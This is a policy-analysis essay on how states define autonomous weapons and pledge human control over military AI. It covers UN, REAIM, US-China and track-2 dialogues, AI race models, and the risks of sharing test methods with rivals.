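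The Harpy has the first three of China's characteristics because it is lethal, works alone after launch and can't be stopped. It lacks the other two because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn. China's list appears to require all five, so the Harpy would not count as unacceptable. Neither would a modern drone that used image recognition to hunt for tanks, as long as engineers locked its software before the flight.

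A weapon with all five characteristics would already be illegal, because the law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks. It would also be useless to a rational commander. China could therefore ban it without giving up anything it wanted.

It is reasonable for China to propose banning fewer weapons than it would regulate, and it has proposed conditions for the rest. Its December 2021 paper on military AI called on states to keep weapons under human control at all times and ensure that people can suspend them at any moment. The 2022 paper made similar demands of "acceptable" autonomous weapons. Taken literally, these demands are stricter than the American directive, which lets an approved weapon finish a task on its own. A Harpy that nobody can recall would be neither acceptable nor unacceptable under China's criteria, and China has not explained how such weapons should be treated.

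### Russian, American and UN definitions

Russia defines an autonomous weapon as a fully autonomous unmanned device, "other than ordnance", that carries out missions without any operator involvement. A one-way attack drone may well count as ordnance, which would exclude most of the weapons that worry other governments. Russia accepts that humans should have control but says each state should choose what form that control takes. It was one of three countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024, while 166 voted in favour.

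On 4 September 2026, the UN experts settled on a broader description, which covers weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and attack a target, causing death, without a human operator intervening. The expert group's earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had described a "functionally integrated" combination of parts. Aurel Sari, a scholar of international law, argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that dropping this phrase matters. A missile and its launcher are built for each other, but in a network of sensors and computers, any of several devices might find the target. Under the new wording, a sensor could become part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can supply one with data.

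| Definition | What counts | Does it cover the original Harpy? |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | A weapon with all five characteristics | No, because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn |
| Russia | A fully autonomous device, other than ordnance, with no operator involvement | Probably not, because it destroys itself on the target |
| United States, 2023 | A weapon that selects and attacks targets without further operator intervention | Yes |
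| UN experts, 2026 | A combination that can identify, select and lethally attack a target without an operator's intervention | Yes |

All four definitions are compatible with a promise to keep humans in control. A Chinese and an American diplomat could sign the same sentence about autonomous weapons even if one of them believed it applied to none of his country's weapons.

### The American-led declaration

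In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which largely turned the Pentagon's rules into an international pledge. States that endorse it should give each military AI system a well-defined use, test it throughout its life, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration covers testing and evaluation more fully than the UN's guiding principles do.

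American diplomats revised the text before they gathered endorsements that November. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of military AI. The final version contains neither provision, though it still refers to a responsible human chain of command. Dropping them presumably made the text easier to accept, and by the end of 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed it.

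Neither China nor Russia endorsed the declaration, so it has spread American practice mainly to American allies and partners, who could have learned it anyway through joint exercises and staff exchanges.

### Three summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which at first attracted both the United States and China. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report in Dawn, says China endorsed neither the 2023 nor the 2024 text, but China did endorse the 2023 text. Russia did not attend the first summit because the Dutch hosts had not invited it.

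| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

At the third summit, in A Coruña, the hosts proposed 20 principles. According to Dawn, these affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command. They also stressed risk assessments, robust testing, and training for the people who operate military AI. Governments would share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security", so any of them could choose to share nothing.

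Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the A Coruña Declaration on the day. Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some delegations hesitate. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, counted 40 endorsements later that month and noted that this was the first REAIM document that neither China nor the United States supported. The Spanish foreign ministry's list, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has since grown to 45 countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Turkey.

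Few signatories have a main rival that also signed. Ukraine signed but Russia did not, Pakistan signed but India did not, South Korea signed but North Korea did not, and Armenia signed but Azerbaijan did not. Greece and Turkey both signed, but they are NATO allies as well as rivals. The pledge does little to reassure a country about a neighbour's autonomous weapons if that neighbour hasn't signed it.

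### What the United States and Russia cut in September 2026

The UN experts' draft had become fairly specific by the summer of 2026. In an August working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) praised a paragraph that required human judgement and control and set out four practical measures for achieving them. Another paragraph required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Testers could have assessed reliability by measuring a failure rate, and traceability by checking for a record of how the software chose its target.

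American and Russian diplomats removed most of the pledge on the last day of talks. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, a summary by the Indian news agency IANS (2026) of a Washington Post investigation, says that they spent nearly 15 hours revising the text in a closed meeting. They struck out the words "predictable" and "reliable", a clause on ethics, and a requirement that people review AI-identified targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch added that references to traceability, explainability, and the design and development of the weapons had also been removed. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, roughly twice as many as most others.

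The final report still says that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but the two countries removed the parts of the safeguard that somebody could have checked.

Some governments also wanted to limit the remaining phrase. Turkey, which endorsed the A Coruña principles, said for the record that the words "control" and "human judgment" set no new legal standard. According to the UN transcript, it added that they should not be read as requiring constant direct control of a weapon.

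The cuts don't prove that the United States had stopped believing in reliable weapons. Its own directive requires thorough testing, and a government may follow a rule at home while refusing to let foreign lawyers hold it to the same wording. A report from China's state news agency, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), told Chinese readers that several of the deleted clauses resembled parts of the American directive. Chinese officials therefore know that Washington declined to commit internationally to a standard it applies to itself. If the Pentagon drops the same wording from its revised directive, the more charitable explanation will be much less plausible.

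### The failure to agree on treaty talks

In November 2026 the CCW's members met to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for one, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed through the final night. Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account is detailed and agrees with news reports on the result. The conference began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol. By Friday night the proposal was for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still included the word "negotiate" and the phrase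 "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone. The members agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and to decide later whether it would be binding.

*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News (2026), quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the outcome a "significant achievement", though she also spoke of a glass half full or half empty. The convention's record since it limited landmines in 1996 is discouraging. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites the Guardian's observation that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in the 30 years since. Its members did agree in 2003 on how to deal with unexploded munitions after a war.

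Russia argued in November that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The United States said it preferred voluntary norms, though it had turned down a set of them in A Coruña nine months earlier.

### Biden, Xi and nuclear weapons

The clearest pledge between rivals covers only nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their published accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny having agreed to it.

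Even so, the statement commits the two governments to little. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not cover the software that warns of an incoming attack or lists a president's options. A leader who had six minutes to act on an AI system's false warning would still meet the statement's requirement for human control. The governments announced no way to check compliance, and it is hard to imagine either one letting the other examine its launch procedures.

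### The Shenzhen understanding

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had reached an understanding that military AI decisions should involve humans. He referred to AI as "SI", for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes his remarks.

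Bessent described the pledge's scope in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but in the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He later repeated that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first version would cover a single drone choosing a single truck as its target, but the other two probably wouldn't.

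The narrower version would change very little. Suppose a general orders a campaign against an enemy's air defences and AI then picks 1,000 targets and assigns a drone to each. A human was involved in launching the operation, and none of the 1,000 attacks is a major operation on its own. The American directive already requires more, because a commander must use judgment about where and when to deploy each weapon. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who forwards a computer's plan to the next headquarters is involved in it.

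All of this depends on one cabinet member's recollection in a television interview, and he is not responsible for weapons. The Reuters report contains no Chinese account, and Beijing does not appear to have published a similar one by early December. China may understand the agreement differently, or regard it as a remark in a long conversation. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, which would be an obvious occasion to publish a joint text.

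Reuters paraphrased Bessent as saying that the agreement included "other safeguards", but did not list any. He mentioned no definition of an autonomous weapon, so China could still apply its own list of five characteristics. Nor did he mention verification, which would be very difficult. A satellite can count missile silos, but it cannot detect whether a drone needs an officer's approval to attack, because a software update can remove that requirement without changing how the drone looks. An inspector would have to read the code and then make sure that the drones in the field were running it.

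### Can shared words change what armies do?

The optimistic argument is that a norm often starts as a phrase nobody can enforce. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's 1998 article on international norms describes how they usually spread. Campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt a standard, others join because they don't want to be left out, and eventually officials follow it out of habit. A public promise also helps people inside the system argue for safety measures. For example, a Chinese engineer who wants money for an abort link can quote his government's demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any moment.

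The September talks offer some support for this. American and Russian lawyers had 15 hours to cut whatever they disliked, yet they kept the sentence on human control while deleting other text. They probably judged that removing it would look terrible, which suggests that the norm already influences what governments are willing to say.

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist who studies autonomous weapons, has shown that norms also grow out of military practice. In a 2023 article on human control, she argued that militaries had quietly set a standard over decades of using air-defence systems. These systems detect and track incoming aircraft so fast that the operator often has only seconds to approve a shot and little independent information. Militaries came to accept this reduced human role before diplomats had discussed it. With colleagues, she has also compared Chinese, Russian and American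 behaviour and warned that practice will keep shaping the rules of war if governments fail to agree on law. On this view, the wording of a pledge matters, but bad practice may already have shaped how states interpret it.

Sceptics see decoupling of the kind Meyer and Rowan described, because a pledge of human control rarely constrains commanders when each government decides what it means. Russia endorsed the 2019 principles and then, if Ukrainian intelligence is right, fielded a drone that selects its own targets. The United States promoted testing to other countries in 2023 and halved its own test office two years later.

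There is little evidence that the pledges have changed practice. The American directive came before most of the diplomacy, so it was a source of the shared language rather than a result of it. States that endorsed the American declaration set up working groups in 2024 on assurance, accountability and oversight. These could have spread test methods among friendly armies, but it is unclear how far that work has got. No government has publicly said that it cancelled, delayed or redesigned a weapon because of the UN principles, a REAIM document or an agreement between presidents.

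Activists cited by ABC News say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts, but not yet in large numbers. This could reflect restraint, but unreliable software and armies' fear of hitting their own troops would explain it equally well. The PLA's published equipment requests would be a good place to look for real change. If they began to specify an abort link or a confirmation step for every armed drone, and cited China's stated policy as the reason, the sceptics would have to reconsider.

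### Copied, bargained or already in their interest?

The vocabulary did spread by imitation, though rivals seldom took it directly from each other. Campaigners and the Red Cross promoted "human control", the Pentagon supplied "human judgment", and the chair of the UN talks combined the two. A March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint quotes the result as "context appropriate human judgment and control", a clumsy phrase that is a sign of bargaining. China's five characteristics resemble nothing in American policy, so China evidently wrote its own definition.

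Bargaining also helps explain the nuclear pledge. The United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and in May 2024 an American arms-control official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The Seoul summit's document included similar language that September, and China didn't endorse it. Two months later Xi agreed to the principle in a meeting with Biden, but Russia did not follow. China may have objected to other parts of the Seoul text, but it may also have preferred to make the concession directly to Washington, where it could earn some goodwill.

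China's leaders did not need to be persuaded to keep control of their own nuclear weapons, because the Party insists on commanding the armed forces. An American president has just as little reason to hand over the decision to start a war. Even the Soviet Union kept people in control of a nuclear launch. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how Soviet designers considered a system that would retaliate automatically if an attack killed the leadership. The system they built, Perimeter, left the final step to a few officers in a deep bunker.

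Self-interest also explains which decisions the pledges cover. A leader who wants to protect his own authority will insist that a human decide whether to use nuclear weapons or start a major operation, because that human is himself or someone he appointed. He has less reason to care whether a sergeant confirms each drone strike, although that confirmation may matter far more to the people near the target. The 2024 and 2026 understandings cover the leader's decisions but not the sergeant's. If the two countries had been copying a safeguard designed to protect civilians, they would more likely have started by requiring human confirmation of individual strikes.

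Human control over nuclear launch is therefore best classed as a practice that governments adopted independently and later described in shared language. For other weapons, governments have so far copied the pledge of human control in form only, because each government's definitions exempt most of what it wants to build. The UN draft required weapons to be predictable and reliable until the United States and Russia removed those requirements.

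## Whether giving a rival safety knowledge makes it safer

American and Russian diplomats struck the words "predictable" and "reliable" from the UN text in September 2026. American and Chinese specialists have spent years in unofficial "track 2" dialogues discussing how to make military AI more reliable. Academics and former officials can speak fairly freely there because nothing they agree on binds a government. The case for these talks is that a rival that knows more about safety will have fewer accidents. But the rival might also use the knowledge to build better weapons, or use its safer weapons more often.

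### Twenty-two practices for testing

In December 2024, after nearly two years of discussion, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts finished a white paper on testing military AI. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises it. The group wanted to see whether experts from different countries could agree on how to test these systems, and it settled on 22 practices. Earlier meetings had included people with military, diplomatic, intelligence, legal and computing backgrounds, some of them from Russia.

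Many of the experts' recommendations are specific enough to be useful. The experts say testers should collect data in conditions as close as possible to those the system will face in service. Test plans should state how far testers will rely on simulation and how they will check that it is realistic, especially if an enemy will try to deceive the system. Testers should test the whole system as well as its parts, and look for hazards again before a force uses it in a new setting. They should also pay special attention to further training of language models, which can weaken a model's refusals.

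Other practices are meant for governments, which should publish parts of their testing processes, share lessons with each other and consider standards for investigating serious accidents. Until they have more experience, they should follow the precautionary principle by proceeding slowly when they don't know what a system will do. Defense Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 strategy instead treated delay as the greater danger.

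The summary names no government that has adopted the practices. Their influence would be hard to trace because the American directive on autonomous weapons already required realistic tests in 2023, and the Pentagon issued its manual on the operational testing of AI in the same month as the white paper. A later Chinese regulation that repeated one of the less obvious practices in similar words would be better evidence of influence. The experts may have found it easier to agree because none of the practices, at least as summarised, sets a limit on errors.

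### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. The two teams wrote parallel lists of terms, and the American list is in Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025), they had not finalised a shared glossary by October 2025. The Chinese side had begun to explain what it meant by "meaningful human control", but the American list did not include the phrase.

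Melanie Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, proposes ways to decide which AI accidents and misuses the two governments should address first. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official and one of three other dialogue members who respond in the same publication, suggests that the two countries develop a common list of failure types and exchange their testing principles and documents, but "not code". He also wants them to announce exercises with drone swarms and share the safety lessons afterwards. He would require a person to authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters, such as when a fighter intercepts a patrol aircraft.

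Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant, proposes detailed logs of errors, such as a drone misidentifying a target. He also warns that in many systems with a human nominally in or on the loop, that person often provides only "formal approval or symbolic oversight". This is essentially what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Logs could help expose it by recording how often an operator rejected a wrong recommendation.

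In September 2026 the dialogue produced further proposals, which Brookings published as *Advancing human control of military AI*. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes them. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed that AI should never decide independently to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries couldn't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.

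Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. If one side's defensive software responded to suspicious activity and the other side took this for an attack, the first side could call to explain that the response was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. But in February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman, a China scholar whom Baptista and Chen cite, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. A hotline would therefore help little in a crisis that lasted minutes.

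Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when Baptista and Chen wrote. About a week later, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both governments. This evidence doesn't justify giving the experts much credit, because American officials had proposed the channel before the summit for their own reasons. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the arrangements include no enforcement or verification. She regards them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make each side more transparent to the other.

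Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be the first official sharing of test methods, but it concerns AI models in general, not weapons. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear systems might have more potential than other AI agreements, and Perry World House has started a project to look for some.

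### Races in which safety costs speed

Researchers have used simple mathematical models to study why rivals might neglect safety even when they all fear a disaster. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model. In it, several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up to win.

| Variable | Meaning | Range |
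|---|---|---|
| Capability | How good the team is at building AI | 0 to a chosen maximum |
| Safety | The chance that the team's AI causes no disaster | 0 to 1 |
| Enmity | How much a team minds a rival winning | 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster) |

The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus enmity. The results also depend on the number of teams and what they know about each other.

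Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 0.5, and both teams know that the leader's capability is 0.2 higher. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up can expect a value of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from losing. But it could win by choosing a safety level just below 0.4, which would be worth almost 0.4, so it will do that. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.4. Losing is then worth only 0.2 to the runner-up, but it would have to go below a safety level of 0.2 to win, so it gains nothing by trying, and the leader wins with a 60% chance of disaster.

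In this two-team case, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. A lead of 0.4 would reduce the chance of disaster to 20%. If the lead stayed at 0.2 but enmity rose to 1, the chance would be 80%.

More knowledge can also make the race more dangerous. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and enmity is still 0.5. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose complete safety. If both teams know both capabilities, the average chance of disaster is about 42%, because they often discover that the race is close.

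Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that when capabilities are revealed, rivals who learn that they are close may cut corners, but rivals who learn that they are far apart have less reason to. Openness therefore isn't always dangerous. Its effect also depends on what a government reveals, because a government can describe a test without revealing its score, which would show how good its system is.

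Secrecy about whether a rival has stopped racing can be dangerous too. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies whose technology could cause a disaster for all of them. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each company wants to stop only if its rivals do. If they can't monitor one another well, the race becomes a war of attrition.

The most important assumption in the Armstrong model is that safety slows a team down. If it didn't, every team in the model would choose complete safety, however much it hated its rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), another race model, likewise treats safety as "a tax on capability". The Armstrong model also assumes that one team wins outright, that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. These last three assumptions don't fit military AI very well, because several armies will field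 AI weapons at the same time, any of those weapons can fail, and most failures will hurt only the people nearby.

The model can still help judge a plan to share safety knowledge. Return to the example with a 60% chance of disaster, and suppose the teams exchange test methods that halve how much safety work slows them down. The leader can then raise its safety level to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. But if the exchange instead teaches the runner-up something that halves the leader's advantage, safety drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If it does both, the effects cancel out and the chance stays at 60%. Nobody has measured either effect for military AI, so it is too early to say which is usually larger.

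### Safer weapons used more often

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety rules for American cars had not reduced road deaths, because drivers who felt better protected took more risks. Later studies have mostly found that this extra risk-taking cancels only part of the benefit. But in principle, people could take enough extra risk to make a safeguard harmful.

Total risk is the risk per use multiplied by the number of uses. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, each with a 2% chance of attacking the wrong target. It can expect 20 mistakes. If better testing cuts the chance to 1% and the army responds by launching 3,000 drones, it can expect 30.

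A safeguard that halves the risk per use does not reduce total risk if use at least doubles. Larger improvements are harder to cancel out. If testing cut the risk per use by 90%, use would have to rise tenfold before the benefit disappeared.

For military AI, the offsetting effect is most likely where unreliability is the main limit on use. Drones that choose their own targets may be an example. They can be cheap to make, and commanders may be holding back partly because they fear hitting their own troops, so a test method that removed this fear could lead to many more launches. The effect is much less likely for software that warns of missile attacks. A country already runs that software all day, so a lower rate of false alarms should mean fewer false alarms.

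A rival can also change how it uses a system in ways that don't show up in the number of launches. If China had coded locks it trusted, it might feel safer keeping more nuclear warheads on missiles, which would create new opportunities for accidents. Officers may also check a program less carefully as it improves. If software makes a mistake in 2% of cases and an officer catches half of them, mistakes get through in 1% of cases. Halving the software's error rate would not lower that figure if the officer stopped checking.

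Even AI that works properly could make war harder to control by speeding it up. CNAS (2021) notes that Chinese scholars call combat too fast for people to follow a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". Better testing wouldn't prevent this and might make commanders more willing to allow it.

Civilians might still be safer overall, despite the ten additional mistakes, if the extra 2,000 drones replaced unguided artillery shells. A fair comparison therefore has to include what the army would otherwise have fired.

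The offsetting effect also depends on the type of safeguard. Reliability testing makes a weapon more attractive to commanders, so it can increase use. A rule that an officer must approve each attack slows the weapon down, so it probably won't increase use. Armies have the most reason to copy the safeguards that make their weapons more useful, and those are also the most likely to increase use.

### What rivals could share without helping each other's weapons

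Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four dangers of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance powerful AI everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

They then use these criteria to compare four kinds of cooperation. Verification (checking the other side's claims about its systems) and shared protocols seem easier than shared infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly consist of what everyone already knows, so they needn't reveal much. Evaluations are riskier because a good test of a dangerous ability gives a developer a score to improve. Some test techniques also raise performance directly. For example, asking a language model to "think step by step"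 produced much better answers on many tasks.

Bucknall and colleagues write about AI safety in general and do not assess military tests. Their criteria, applied to weapons, suggest that how much detail a government shares matters more than the subject.

| What a government might share | Help for the rival's weapons | Secrets exposed | Opportunity for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test principles | Small | Few | Very little |
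| Test data and scoring software | Large | Many | Yes, if the rival runs the software |
| Categories of failure | Small | Few | Very little |
| Detailed failure reports | Moderate | Many | The rival can exploit the faults |
| Standards for operators' screens and controls | Small to moderate | Few, if general | Very little |

A test principle might be to test a drone again after retraining its software, or to try to jam its radio during trials. Published American guidance already includes these ideas, so sharing them gives little away. Sharing the images that an American laboratory uses to test target recognition would give away more, because a Chinese engineer could train software on them and could also learn which Chinese vehicles the Americans find hard to recognise.

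Failure reports have a similar problem. The two governments could fairly safely agree on categories such as "wrong target", "lost link" and "failure to stop", and on which accidents to report. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition of an AI incident as a starting point for civilian reporting. But if a government reported that a missile's software can't detect tanks under wet camouflage netting, an enemy could use netting to hide its tanks. The government could share the details once engineers had fixed the fault in every missile, as long as the report didn't give clues to similar faults.

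Standards for the screens and controls an operator uses seem the best candidate to share with a rival. They could require a screen to show how old a target's data is, or a stop command to work the same way on every drone. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but some of the crew reported it descending. A clearer display might have helped, and a rule requiring one would not reveal how the ship's radar works.

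Interface standards carry some risk. A better screen can help an operator attack faster, and a rival who knows exactly how many seconds an operator needs could send more targets at once than the operator can handle. General standards avoid most of this risk, but it is also easier to adopt them formally without following them.

### Reliability as a military advantage

A serious argument for keeping test methods secret is that they could help a rival build more effective weapons. An army needs about 180 missiles to destroy 90 targets if half of them hit, but only about 100 if nine in ten hit. If an American test method helped Chinese engineers find and fix the faults behind those extra misses, the PLA could destroy the same targets with about 80 fewer missiles. Chinese specialists have named weak standards and testing among their main problems, so the United States could be giving up a real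 advantage by sharing its methods.

Detailed test methods could also help an enemy fool the system. Kahl himself says that the transparency an agreement requires may create security weaknesses and fears of espionage, so an attempt to reassure a rival could make both governments more suspicious.

However, a rival's accident can start a war. CNAS (2022) warns that weapons on high alert could mistake a routine incident for an attack and respond automatically. It adds that American and Chinese nuclear command systems still require a human decision, but shipboard defence systems do not. A Chinese ship that fired at an American aircraft by mistake could kill Americans even if the Pentagon had tested its own weapons thoroughly. China-US Focus similarly describes how fast AI-enabled combat could turn an isolated incident into a confrontation that neither side can contain.

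The two arguments partly concern different failures. If a Chinese missile misses an American base during a war, the United States benefits from the fault. If a Chinese ship's software mistakes an American patrol aircraft for an attacker in peacetime, both countries suffer. American officials therefore have good reason to hide methods that mainly improve wartime accuracy and to share those that mainly prevent peacetime mistakes.

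This distinction is hard to apply to software, because a program that gets better at recognising harmless aircraft also gets better at recognising hostile ones. It is easier to apply to rules. Requiring human authorisation in routine encounters, as Kahl proposes, would prevent some dangerous mistakes without improving anyone's missiles, and so would giving advance notice of drone exercises.

A country that shares safety knowledge also can't easily check how a rival uses it. Under a 1987 missile treaty, inspectors used neutron detectors to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour in advance. The United States could share a test for peacetime misidentification and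 never learn whether the Chinese navy used it to keep an unsafe system off its ships or just to improve its targeting.

The case for sharing is therefore strongest for general test principles, categories of failure, interface standards and rules for peacetime encounters. It is weak for test data and detailed reports of unfixed faults. The experts' 22 practices don't yet fit any of the five outcomes, because nobody has shown that a military adopted or rejected them. The two governments agreed to create the incident channel together, so it isn't a case of one copying the other.
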